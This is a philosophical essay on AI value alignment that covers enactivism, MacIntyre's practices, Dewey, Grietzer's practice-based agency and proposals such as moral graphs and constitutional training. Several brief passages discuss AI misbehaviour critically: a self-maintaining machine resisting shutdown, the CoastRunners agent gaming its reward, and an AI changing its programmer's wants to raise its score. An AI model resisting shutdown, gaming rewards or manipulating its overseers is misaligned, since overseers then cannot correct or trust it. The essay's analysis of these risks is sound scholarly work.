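
1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it, and what is relevant to it depends on the kind of being it is. So what it values depends on the kind of being it is.
2. Beings of a similar kind will share values. So if AI systems and humans were similar kinds of being, they would share values.

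He therefore proposes "ontological alignment", which means making AI as similar to humans as possible in its way of existing. Such an AI would have a body, live in a social and physical environment, extend its abilities with tools, and be a precarious system that has to maintain itself.

The second step claims too much. Two nurses are the same kind of being but may want different things for the same patient, so values must also depend on something else, such as upbringing or experience. Cannon concedes that similarity guarantees nothing, noting that humans are very alike yet have built nuclear weapons that threaten their own existence. He expects similarity to produce a shared "problem-space" rather than shared solutions, so that a machine would at least understand why getting rid of people is no answer to climate change. Even this more modest aim may not require similarity, because two different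 kinds of being could come to find the same thing relevant by different routes. This leaves open whether a language model could do so without a body.

Precariousness also carries a risk. Russell warns that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee, for example, once it is off. A machine built on Cannon's plan would care about survival for its own sake, not just as a means to another goal, and that could make it harder to switch off.

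Cannon himself raises a different problem. He places approaches on a scale from "low bandwidth" alignment, in which a machine reasons as people do but remains a machine, to "high bandwidth" alignment, in which it shares their way of existing. He regards the two as compatible, but high bandwidth alignment is much harder to reach and may remove the reason for building the machine. A hospice might want a system because it never tires and could attend to forty patients at once, but the more its existence resembled a nurse's, the more it would share her limits. Cannon suggests that this trade-off may arise only for the enactive approach, and he values it mainly because it makes people ask what they want from AI.

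### From staying alive to "ought"

Sugar is good for a bacterium, but that gives nobody else a reason to provide it. Human ways of life raise the same difficulty. A hospice whose staff all believe in blunt answers can keep itself going very well. It trains new nurses to be blunt, and a nurse who hesitates disrupts the routine. If norms are whatever keeps a pattern going, then bluntness is a norm there, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to be blunt.

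Enactivists have tried to close this gap by looking at interaction. Dierckxsens reports that Cassandra Pescador and Laura Mojica argue that people who interact always risk harming each other's autonomy, and that this risk makes them responsible for protecting it. Autonomy here includes the ability to maintain and develop one's own identity. On this view, the staff could be wrong by a standard that does not depend on their customs, because giving a patient a number without warning might take away his chance to face death in his own way.

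This is a clearer moral standard than survival, but the step to responsibility needs a further premise, because a bully also knows that other people are vulnerable and takes advantage of it. Pescador and Mojica need to explain why vulnerability calls for protection. Korsgaard faces a similar difficulty in moving from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's. Andrés Segovia-Cuéllar, writing in the same collection, thinks enactivists still have to say which features of social life make a norm moral rather than merely customary. Di Paolo and De Jaegher, more modestly, accept that an account of how human beings develop leaves open what people should do, and they regard this openness as a consequence of the theory.

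### Strangers and justice

Drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, Fabrice Métais and Mario Villalobos argue that sense-making begins with a creature's concern for its own continuation, whereas ethics often begins with concern for someone else's. *In your face* notes that psychologists mostly study how people recognise faces and read minds from them, while philosophers influenced by Levinas place the face at the centre of ethics. For Levinas, meeting another person's face is already meeting a demand, most starkly the demand not to kill. Métais and Villalobos think enactivism can describe how people communicate and care for each other, but that an ethical relation also requires this sensitivity to another person.

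Dierckxsens (2020), in *Enactive Cognition and the Other*, makes a related criticism. He thinks that participatory sense-making understates how far other people remain beyond our understanding. Someone who treats a patient struggling with an artificial limb may have every relevant skill and still have no access to what the patient is going through, but their responsibility remains even where their skill no longer helps. He also mentions a psychopathic murderer, whose acts others must respond to even though they can neither understand nor undo them. He thinks that calling such acts failed participation misses the point.

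Di Paolo and De Jaegher reply that otherness is real but never absolute. Strangers become more familiar as people deal with them, and friends can become strangers. Di Paolo and De Jaegher worry that someone who insists others are unknowable will stop trying to know them. They are just as suspicious of warm talk about togetherness, because every "we" leaves somebody out. Their reply answers Métais and Villalobos fairly well for people who meet each other.

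The enactive account is less helpful for people who never interact. While the nurse sits with the dying man, two other patients may be ringing for her, and a third may be at home waiting for a bed. However well attuned she is to the man, she can't learn from that how to divide the hour. Levinas doesn't solve this problem either, because his ethics also begins face to face. Dierckxsens discusses critics who find a contradiction between Levinas's unlimited responsibility to one person and the comparisons that justice requires.

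Dierckxsens acknowledges that enactivists have no explicit theory of justice, but thinks they can explain how the demand for it arises. His example is small, everyday slights against minorities, such as calling people "illegals". He argues that the unequal interaction is what needs correcting, and that people can feel its injustice without having a theory. Institutions can then extend this concern to people who never meet, and De Jaegher argues that institutions must also stay open to criticism and change. This is a plausible account of how a sense of justice begins, but the hospice still needs a way to compare claims on its beds, which the account does not supply.

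### Is a shared form of life enough?

Humans have similar bodies, depend on each other and learn from each other all their lives, but they are still often cruel. Enactivists have paid attention to this. In her work on moral perception, Van Grunsven (2021) describes the paradox that people usually see others effortlessly as persons who count morally, yet find it remarkably easy to stop seeing them that way. The failures she discusses occur between human beings, so having the right kind of body does not prevent them.

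Learning by participation can even spread the failure. A new nurse at the blunt hospice would learn its bluntness the way she learned everything else, by watching colleagues and adjusting to them. The more attuned she was to them, the faster she would learn it. Michelle Maiese, whose paper Dierckxsens also summarises, accepts that people can be drawn into oppressive practices this way without thinking about it. She distinguishes social influences that expand what a person can notice and do from those that narrow it.

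Lasse Bergmann and Dierckxsens ask how people come to criticise norms they have absorbed. They answer that people need dialogue, but also a personal story and values of their own, which let them resist their group. Di Paolo and De Jaegher put more weight on people a practice has left out, and cite autistic people who have organised to change how researchers study them. At the hospice, the correction might come from a patient who objects, or from a nurse who remembers how her own father was told. A machine that shared the staff's form of life could learn from either, but it could also learn to ignore them, as the staff had.

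## Values as standards internal to practices

Enactivists can describe how a new nurse absorbs the ways of a hospice, but they struggle to say which of those ways make her a better nurse. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that an activity such as medicine has its own standards of good work, which people learn by working under them and can then use to criticise one another.

### Playing chess for sweets

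In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre starts from how much people have disagreed about the virtues. Homer counted physical strength as a virtue. The New Testament praises humility, which Aristotle seems to have regarded as a vice, and Benjamin Franklin added cleanliness and silence. MacIntyre thinks these lists share a common core, and he begins by treating virtues as qualities that people need to take part in practices.

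He uses "practice" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a coherent, complex, cooperative activity that a society has established. By trying to meet the standards of excellence that help to define the activity, participants achieve goods "internal to that form of activity". Over time, this extends what they can do and their idea of what is worth doing. Football, farming and architecture are practices in this sense, but throwing a football well, planting turnips and laying bricks are not.

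To explain internal goods, MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who would rather have sweets. He offers 50 cents' worth of sweets for a weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for a win, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child plays to win, but has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes that in time the child will come to care about things that only chess and games like it can offer, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. A child who cared about these things would defeat only himself or herself by cheating.

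Sweets are an external good, because there are many other ways to get them. Adults play for money, status and prestige, and the more of these one person has, the less there tends to be for everyone else. Internal goods enrich everyone in the practice. MacIntyre's examples are how Turner transformed the painting of the sea and how W. G. Grace transformed batting in cricket.

Someone who only watched the games could not easily tell whether the child was playing for the sweets or for the goods internal to chess, because both motives lead to much the same moves until there is a chance to cheat. A value learner has the same difficulty with any record of good conduct. The program that went round in circles in CoastRunners collected points without finishing the race, much as the child might win sweets by cheating.

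### Learning to judge

MacIntyre calls these goods internal partly because people can describe them only in terms of the practice and examples from it. He also thinks people can recognise them only by taking part, so anyone who hasn't is incompetent to judge them.

MacIntyre's main illustration is portrait painting. Medieval painters painted a saint's face as an icon, and nobody asked whether it looked like the saint. Some Flemish and German painters of the fifteenth century aimed at likeness instead. In MacIntyre's account, Rembrandt combined the two by giving a recognisable face the significance of an icon. An observer who inferred the aim of portraiture from the icons alone would not have included likeness, and nobody in 1450 could have described what Rembrandt would do. MacIntyre concludes that practices never have a goal "fixed for all time", because their goals change with their history.

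He says that judging paintings takes the competence of a painter or of "someone willing to learn systematically what the painter has to teach". A critic who has never painted could meet that condition. Judges may therefore need a long apprenticeship in judging, but not experience of doing the work.

Newcomers also have to accept that the standards of the practice are better than their own taste. People who come to Bartók's last quartets sure of their own judgement will never learn to hear them. MacIntyre thinks this rules out any view on which such judgements merely express feelings, but Blackburn's expressivism also lets people criticise and improve their own sensibilities. MacIntyre's point still counts against using untrained preferences as the measure of value. If people who had never listened to chamber music compared recordings of it, a reward model trained on their choices would learn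 the preferences that musical training tries to change.

MacIntyre argues that practitioners need honesty, justice and courage because they have to listen to criticism, give others due credit and take risks for the work. Different societies can honour the same virtue in different ways. Lutheran pietists taught their children always to tell everyone the truth, while traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell strangers the truth, for fear of witchcraft. MacIntyre thinks both codes acknowledge truthfulness. By that measure, a hospice that gives every patient a numerical prognosis and one that waits for the right moment could both be truthful, and a designer would still not know which to copy.

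### Ends that people revise

The American pragmatist John Dewey had already argued, in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), that people discover what to value by acting. They start valuing when something is wrong with their situation. They form an "end-in-view", an idea of how to put it right, and then find out what achieving that end requires and what else it brings about. If the results disappoint them, they revise the end as well as the means. Dewey borrows Charles Lamb's comic story about villagers who first tasted roast pork after a house burned down with pigs inside, and who went on burning houses to get more. Their mistake was to value the pork without considering what they were doing to get it.

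Dewey and MacIntyre both deny that ends stay fixed while people look for means, but they differ about who can test an end. Much of Dewey's evidence consists of consequences, which an outsider can often observe as well as a practitioner can. If patients who hear a number at once stop asking questions, a visiting researcher could notice this before the nurses do.

Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, apply Dewey's approach to projects that try to bring new technology into line with society's values. They examine two leading methods. René von Schomberg takes the values from European treaties and charters, while Jack Stilgoe and colleagues turn to the people with a stake in an innovation. Boenink and Kudina think both methods can lead people into an "entity trap", in which they come to see values as ready-made things that someone only has to collect,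 because words such as "privacy" and "autonomy" are nouns.

Boenink and Kudina propose instead to study valuing as it happens. Someone who drives to work every day may have started because there was no bus, and does not decide each morning that comfort matters more than sustainability. An inverse reinforcement learning system that assumed a bus was available would infer that the driver prefers comfort, and a survey might record a commitment to sustainability that never affects how the driver travels. Boenink and Kudina would ask what problem the routine originally solved and whether it still fits the driver's circumstances.

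They make a similar point about medicine. Doctors and patients have come to value patient autonomy so highly that many countries protect it by law, but a doctor still has to work out what it requires when Mr Smith arrives with a minor complaint for the third week in a row. The general value summarises earlier cases and gives the doctor somewhere to start. When values conflict, people can rank them or trade one off against the other, but they can also reconsider what a value requires. A nurse who feels torn between candour and kindness may come to see that candour never required her to speak before the patient was ready.

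Boenink and Kudina admit that this work takes time, that the results from one ward may not apply to the next, and that a researcher's methods help shape the findings. They also limit their claim to identifying values and take no position on how to justify them. Their account could help explain how the blunt hospice came to be that way, for example because its founders had seen doctors lie to the dying, but the staff could not use it to decide whether to stop being blunt.

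### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) applies MacIntyre's idea to AI. Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, criteria for evaluating actions, and resources. In a practice that suits rational agents, actions that score well by its criteria tend to lead to more such actions.

The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many qualities that mathematics can have, such as elegance, clarity and strength. He says the best work is also part of a larger story and leads to further good work of many kinds. Mathematicians sense that such work is "on to something" before they can say what. Tao also observes that work with one good quality tends to lead to work with the others, and he tentatively conjectures that a single notion of mathematical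 quality may underlie them all.

One could interpret this in terms of means and ends. The elegant proofs and strong theorems would be valuable in themselves, and a mathematician's sense of the larger story would be valuable because it helps produce them. Grietzer concedes that this reading is possible but calls it artificial. Grietzer instead takes the fact that the good qualities promote one another as evidence that mathematicians are right to value the whole. Tao's remarks fit either interpretation, so they illustrate Grietzer's view but don't prove it.

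Grietzer sums up the resulting way of acting as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness kindly. This works only where, in ordinary circumstances, the best action within the practice is roughly the one that does most for its future. Grietzer gives an exception in which some long division isn't good mathematics but would be very good for mathematics, because a billionaire has promised 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie does it by hand.

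The restriction to x-like means also protects a practice from its own supporters. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's work on fraud to argue that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably resort to fraud and propaganda. Each would then make the future of science depend on their own opinion of what is true. If they try to influence science only through good research, other scientists can find their mistakes.

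### A score for whole histories

Grietzer claims there is a "type mismatch" between this kind of agency and an optimiser that assigns values to outcomes and then looks for the best means. Someone trying to maximise the total amount of excellent philosophy would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greek philosophy, and whether a second copy counted for less than the first. Grietzer thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers. A working philosopher never faces them, because she only has to compare ways her discipline might continue.

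Yet Grietzer's own rule for a kind agent adds two utility functions. One scores the kindness of the present action, up to a limit, and the other scores the expected kindness of the agent's future actions, up to a much lower limit. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3. If the night nurse stays with the dying man all evening, her action might score 8 for present kindness and 1 for future kindness, a total of 9. Leaving slightly early for a course that would make her better with patients for years might score 7 and 2.5, a total of 9.5, so she goes. Abandoning him in distress to secure a post where she could help thousands might score 1 for the present and at most 3 for the future, so she refuses no matter how many people she could help.

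The notes to the essay accept that anyone can rewrite any policy as a utility function. The construction is simple if the function applies to whole histories, including what the agent does, and not just to how things turn out:

u(h) = 1 if every action of the agent in history h is one that a good practitioner would take at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that maximises u will do what a good practitioner would do. Utility functions can therefore describe practice-based agency, and Grietzer claims only that the functions that do so are unnatural.

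That weaker claim still has some force. Whoever writes down u must already know what a good nurse would do on every possible night, so the function doesn't help anyone find this out. It also gives no guidance on new cases because, as with McDowell's number series, countless versions of u match on every night so far but differ on the next one.

A practice whose standards change is even harder to write down as a function. If the function uses today's standards, a machine that maximises it will treat the next Rembrandt as a failure. If it uses whatever standards practitioners will later accept, the machine can raise its score by changing the practitioners, like Yudkowsky's AI that makes its programmer want iron. A designer could count only changes that come about through good work and honest argument, but the function would then already have to distinguish good work from bad, which is what the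 designer needed the function to do.

The two-part rule, which Grietzer calls a first pass, can make the nurse's preferences inconsistent over time. On Monday, she counts Tuesday's behaviour only as part of her future total, so she could want herself to abandon a patient on Tuesday for the sake of the new post. On Tuesday, abandoning him is her present action, and she refuses. Because she ranks the same two futures differently on the two days, she might even try on Monday to prevent herself from refusing. No single score for histories can produce both rankings, although u can still reproduce what she actually does.

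The mismatch may also matter less for language models than the essay implies. A reward model for a chatbot scores replies in context, so it can already give a low score to an unkind way of doing good. Grietzer's appendix proposes a similar reward model that rates how kind an action is, with a cap on the total reward. Human experts would then use their own grasp of kindness to judge whether the trained system can serve as the basis for a better reward model, and the process would repeat.

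### Cruel and competing practices

Torturers can train apprentices, refine their methods and take pride in skills that only other torturers appreciate. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre doubts that torture is a practice in his sense, but he doesn't want his case to depend on this, and he allows that some practices may simply be evil. His argument for the virtues doesn't rule out such practices, because it only establishes that practitioners need to be honest, fair and brave with one another. Torturers could meet that standard while disregarding their victims.

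Grietzer's definition has the same gap. Brutal training produces brutal soldiers, who train others brutally, so people can succeed in promoting cruelty cruelly. Grietzer acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves, and guards against this by treating kindness, honesty and respect as practices that govern how people carry out all the others. This would rule out torture and stop an AI marriage therapist on Mars from stripping the Earth for computing power to help one couple. But if cruelty can sustain itself too, somebody has to judge that kindness is better for a reason other than that it sustains itself.

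Good practices can also conflict. The nurse may have a daughter who needs her at home on the night the man is dying. The standards of nursing cover how to care for him, and those of family life cover how to be a good mother, but neither determines which she should put first. Grietzer would have her choose kindly and honestly, which is sensible advice, but she could follow it whether she stays with the man or goes home to her daughter.

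A third worry is that respect for practices protects the status quo. MacIntyre has a good answer when an institution is at fault. Medicine is a practice, whereas a hospital is an institution, which has to concern itself with money, power and status. Practices need institutions to survive, but institutions tend to corrupt them, and practitioners need the virtues to resist. If the managers of the blunt hospice imposed its rule because quick answers save staff time, a nurse can object by appealing to the standards of good nursing. She has less to appeal to if her colleagues sincerely believe that bluntness is good nursing.

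Boenink and Kudina sensibly recommend studying practices mainly for situations that are largely acceptable but could be better. When a situation is widely considered wrong, they think a list of agreed values may be essential for showing where it falls short of a moral minimum.

### A life and a tradition

MacIntyre's full account of virtue starts with practices and has two further stages, the unity of a human life and a moral tradition. A person who nurses, raises a child and plays chess also has one life, which she can understand as a story, and she can ask what would make that life good. MacIntyre describes the good life as one spent seeking the good life, and he counts the qualities people need for that search among the virtues.

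This lets the nurse ask what leaving the man, or failing her daughter, would mean in the life she is trying to lead, which is a better question than either of her roles gives her. She may not find an answer, since both choices might belong to a good life. The question also doesn't rule out cruelty, because a committed torturer's life may be highly unified.

According to MacIntyre, people in a tradition that is in good order correct its past views and leave its present ones open to correction. They also keep arguing about what its goods are, so someone who defers to the tradition isn't only deferring to current opinion. In explaining Aristotle, he adds that people who found a community for a shared purpose, such as a hospital, need more than a list of virtues. Because being brave and modest doesn't excuse a man who commits murder, they also have to prohibit acts that destroy the bonds between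 them, such as killing the innocent, theft, perjury and betrayal.

These prohibitions protect members of the community, but the victims of cruelty have historically been largely people whom a community left out. Aristotle thought some virtues were available only to rich men of high status. The New Testament made its central virtues available to slaves, and Thomas Aquinas later combined its thinking with Aristotle's. The tradition therefore improved, but partly by absorbing ideas that would have appalled Aristotle.

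MacIntyre's politics show that he doesn't intend to defend the status quo. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he began as a Marxist looking for rational grounds to condemn Stalinism. The encyclopedia's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* says he aims to fundamentally transform liberal capitalist society. It is harder to say whether his theory entitles him to such criticism. First Things' *The Virtues of Alasdair MacIntyre* quotes his later claim that people become rational only by taking part in "a rational practice-based community". If so, a critic has to rely on standards that some community taught her.

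He answers in that later work, *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), that a tradition can fail by its own standards. Its members may face problems they cannot solve, then find that a rival tradition both solves them and explains why their own could not. This is a real test, and the staff of the blunt hospice could fail it if they kept seeing patients withdraw after hearing the number and had no explanation. But they would first have to see the withdrawal as a problem. If they mistook it for calm acceptance, they could go on for years without a crisis, and a machine that had learned the work from them would probably make the same mistake.

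## Alignment proposals that do not assume a fixed target

Some alignment researchers still want machines to learn from people, but instead of a person's reward function, the machines would learn public standards, the considerations people attend to when they choose, or the corrections users make as they work with a system. Grietzer's plan for an AI that promotes kindness kindly is similar. The proposals differ in how many of the four assumptions behind a fixed target they drop.

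### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, calls the view it opposes "preferentist" and divides it into four theses. The first is that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard. The third is that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and the co-authors describe the theses as a cluster of views, and they think most approaches to alignment assume at least two.

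Their most useful observation is that RLHF raters who compare two chatbot replies usually judge which is more helpful or more truthful, not which they would like to receive. They are judging how good each one is as a chatbot reply. Similarly, a nurse might want to hear her prognosis at once if she were dying, and still rate the gentler reply as better nursing. If raters do judge this way, the reward model learns a rough version of a standard for the job, even though its builders say that it learns people's preferences.

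One proposal is to design narrow AI systems to meet the standards of their tasks, and general assistants to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants. When the options may be incomparable, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request, leaves those values room to change, and may refuse to harm other people. Reward functions are still useful when people are willing to trade one thing against another, as grocery shoppers usually are with quality and cost.

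The fourth thesis has a formal defence. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, if the system's do too, and if the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem also requires that everyone hold the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. It doesn't settle the weights, so a hospice cannot use it to decide how much the daughter's wish to keep the number from her father should count against his own half-formed wish to hear it. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that a person who might turn out to be anyone would choose them. But that argument needs a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's, and Zhi-Xuan and co-authors doubt that even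 a single person's values always fit on one scale.

One contractualist proposal would replace the summing of individual preferences with standards negotiated by the people affected. In contractualism, principles get their authority from agreement among the people who have to live by them. Suppose most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour allowing it, whereas a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. For judgements about harm, developers could recruit raters from the groups most exposed to it, who also tend to know more about its effects.

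This approach does not assume that values are determinate, since they can leave some options unranked, or that they are stable, since people can renegotiate a standard. It still assumes that values are largely recoverable, treating preferences as evidence of the values and norms that produced them. It also assumes that a machine can learn a role's standards from people's judgements without living a human life.

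### Norms learned as a language is

A system that follows negotiated standards needs a way to learn them from fallible teachers. Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) takes language as the model. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, the fuzzy idea people convey with the word "should". He holds that norms result from complex negotiation between people, so they need not maximise anybody's values.

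Demski wants a machine to learn norms the way children learn a language, without treating any scoring rule or kind of feedback as perfect. Children learn from examples, corrections and rules, and any of these can be wrong. Parents misspeak, and a grammar book may leave out exceptions to a rule. A fluent speaker who learned from all of these can later correct them.

Suppose a nurse marks one of the hospice system's replies as too blunt. Her supervisor points out that she marks everything harshly at the end of a double shift, which is feedback about how to interpret her feedback. A year later, the staff decide that the supervisor's own idea of fair marking was mistaken. A conventional reward model has a fixed rule for turning marks into scores, so it can't use the second and third corrections unless its designers rebuild it. Demski's system would accept all three. There could always be another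 level of correction, so he also wants lessons learned at one level to carry over to the others, so that people don't have to give feedback endlessly.

In a review on the AI Alignment Forum, Jérémy objects that language has no single correct usage, and that Demski's technical proposal falls short of his own requirements. Demski could accept the first point, since wards may have customs as regions have dialects, and a newcomer can learn the local one. But a ward's custom, unlike a dialect, can be cruel. The second objection is more serious, because a list of what a good learner would do doesn't explain how to build one. A system that is free to reinterpret corrections might also interpret them in ways that let it ignore them.

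Demski still thinks there is something to get right and that a newcomer to a community can learn it, but he doesn't think any body of evidence settles what it is. He also doesn't need norms to stay fixed, because a competent speaker can keep up with a changing language.

### What people attend to when they choose

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, start with what researchers should ask people. Adapting a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open and consider whether they can talk intimately there. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

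They find these criteria by asking what a person pays attention to when making a choice. Three people may all say they value honesty, but one attends to how strong the evidence is, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and the third to whether the words feel true to who they are. Under this method, they hold three different values. A chatbot interviews each participant and turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. If someone begins with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves.

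This is close to McDowell's idea of salience, since a values card is meant to record which facts stand out for someone. McDowell would doubt that a nurse could also learn from any list when the dying man's fear matters more than his question. Whoever uses the cards still has to judge that, so the cards are better understood as guidance for that person's judgment than as a code that could replace it.

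The next step is to find out how values relate to one another. In a given context, one value is wiser than another for a person if they no longer need the second once they have learned to choose by the first. This might be because the first makes clear what was important about the second, or balances it with something else that matters. Suppose a nurse used to follow a rule of giving patients the facts promptly, and has since learned to ask herself why each patient needs the answer. She will still be prompt with the woman whose sister has to travel, so she no longer needs the old rule.

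Each judgement of this kind becomes an arrow from one value to a wiser one, labelled with its context, and the arrows form a "moral graph". Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. If some people judge that A is wiser than B, and others that D is wiser than A, then D gets credit from both judgements, information that a separate vote on each value would lose.

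They tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, and each arrow was backed by a majority of those who judged it. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value had ended up in a fair place.

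Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value these women expressed most often, "informed autonomy", came up in about 13 of these conversations (22%). As more people's judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank ordering but fell slightly in a simple vote count. PageRank therefore moved a value drawn from experience towards the top without anyone deciding in advance who the experts were. This is thin evidence that the method generally works this way, because it comes from one value on one question.

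The "wiser" judgements are also less independent than they look. Participants read a GPT-4 story about someone who moved from one value to the other, and the researchers had prompted GPT-4 to make the move look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a persuasive story could sway people. Telling each story in both directions would show how much of the agreement came from the storytelling.

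Participants endorsed other people's values about as often when those values came from a different question (38.3%) as when they came from the participant's own question (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise. But their software had first selected cards close to each participant's own value, and the similar rates could also mean that the cards were too general to belong to any one question.

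The method assumes that values are recoverable if the interviewer asks the right questions. It doesn't require full determinacy, because the graph makes no recommendation where people's values remain in conflict, which happened about 4% of the time. It doesn't assume stability either, since people are expected to keep learning. It assumes that outsiders have partial access to a value. Only someone who regularly acts on the value knows well what to attend to, but once that person has put it into words, others can assess it without having lived it.

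### Constitutional training

Developers can also train a model on written principles. In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and uses for Claude, these principles are called a constitution. The model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and the developers train it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace the human raters' comparisons used in RLHF. In a collective version, members of the public propose principles online and vote on one another's suggestions.

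Principles that attract wide support can be very vague. The public exercise produced "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Klingefjord and colleagues took a conversation with a parent whose son hates how his prescribed Ritalin makes him feel, and asked Claude 2.1 to choose the most relevant principle for each turn. Claude picked a principle against appearing to give medical advice, and later one in favour of life, liberty and personal security. Neither helps much in deciding what to say to an overwhelmed parent.

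Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *Full-Stack Alignment*, using the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful might supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. The principle of helpfulness is compatible with all three, and the developers can't be sure the model will interpret it the same way next time.

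McDowell would expect this, because if no code can capture what a kind person knows, any set of principles will depend on the judgement of whoever applies it, and the model's training has to supply that judgement. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that it could work to ask the model for the "good" or "wise" answer and rely on what it has absorbed about those words. But then nobody could tell which values the model was acting on, or make sure that they were better than the average of its training text. The more developers leave to the model's judgement, the more it can respond to the particular case, as the nurse does, but the harder that judgement is for anyone else to check. A longer constitution with reasons and worked examples would narrow the range of interpretations, but it would still rely on the model's judgement in new cases.

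Constitutional training is compatible with more than one view of values. A developer might treat the text as a complete statement of the target, which keeps the assumptions of determinacy and stability, or as provisional advice to a judgement that is still developing, which drops both. In either case, the developer assumes that a model can learn from text and training what words like "kind" require, and so keeps the assumption about outsiders.

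### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to represent values with more structure than a ranking or a piece of text has. They call these representations "thick models of value", after thick concepts, and compare them to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without deciding what they say. A thick model might exclude aims that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. It might require a norm to be one that a community actually follows, or a value to have come from dealing with real moral situations. It could also account for what a norm does for people who have to live together, or for whether a new value corrects an error in an old one. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about healthy living cares more about enjoying physical activity than about improving test results.

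Edelman and colleagues apply the idea to institutions as well as machines. A user wants meaningful contact with friends, but the platform records this as engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. An AI system that did exactly what the company wanted could still fail the user, so Edelman and colleagues think AI systems and institutions have to change together.

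Edelman and colleagues suggest, among other things, an AI intermediary that would bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much they contributed to those consumers' flourishing, as the consumers themselves understood it. But once payment depends on a measure of flourishing, the measure becomes a target, and companies have a reason to raise it whether or not anyone's life improves. Edelman and colleagues recognise that the measure has to resist manipulation and list how to achieve this among their open questions.

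*Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Its main worked example is the moral graph, but all three of the graph's creators also worked on the paper, so the example isn't independent support. The proposal makes much the same assumptions as the graph but is more ambitious about recoverability, because systems would represent people's reasons and shared norms explicitly. The paper suggests, for instance, that a system could recognise a norm as a pattern of collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain.

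### Values that surface in use

All these methods collect at least some values or principles before people use the system. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) think that much of what matters to people becomes clear only while they are using the system. They asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep diaries of moments when a response didn't fit the situation, and then held four workshops of about three hours each.

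One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another, who was planning a study of people's experience of mental illness, received a suggestion from the model that leaving out people in the middle of a crisis failed to respect lived experience. Values seldom came up explicitly in the diaries but became visible when something went wrong, which is when Dewey thought valuing begins.

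The participants then sketched what they would like to have for such moments: a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on, sliders for trading one value against another, and a daily limit on use. Some wanted the option of putting the model aside, which Arzberger and colleagues count as a way of taking part in alignment rather than a failure of it. They note that methods already exist to explain a model's outputs and to steer it without retraining, though they did not build any of the tools the participants imagined.

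The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own academic networks, so it is useful as a source of ideas but does not test them. It also revealed a problem for the proposal, because participants often struggled to identify the value at stake in an incident and to turn that value into something a designer could build. A method that relies on users to articulate their values will have to help them with both steps.

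This proposal drops more assumptions than any of the others. It denies that values are stable or that anyone can collect them all in advance, and it expects people to negotiate them, so there may be no settled answer to find. It also treats the user's own position in the situation as essential. It still assumes that people can tell when something has gone wrong in a particular case.

### Whose negotiation counts?

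Dying patients are badly placed to negotiate with a hospice, because they have little time and the managers and the software supplier have lawyers. If a standard gets its authority from agreement, people who are absent from the discussion may have to live under terms that suited everyone else.

Gabriel's demand for fair principles rules out accepting whatever the strongest parties settle on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests asking what people would agree to from a fair starting position, or which standards nobody could reasonably reject. This protects absent patients, because others can argue on their behalf. But deciding what counts as fair or reasonable requires already having a moral view. Wright made the same point about choosing a morally suitable judge.

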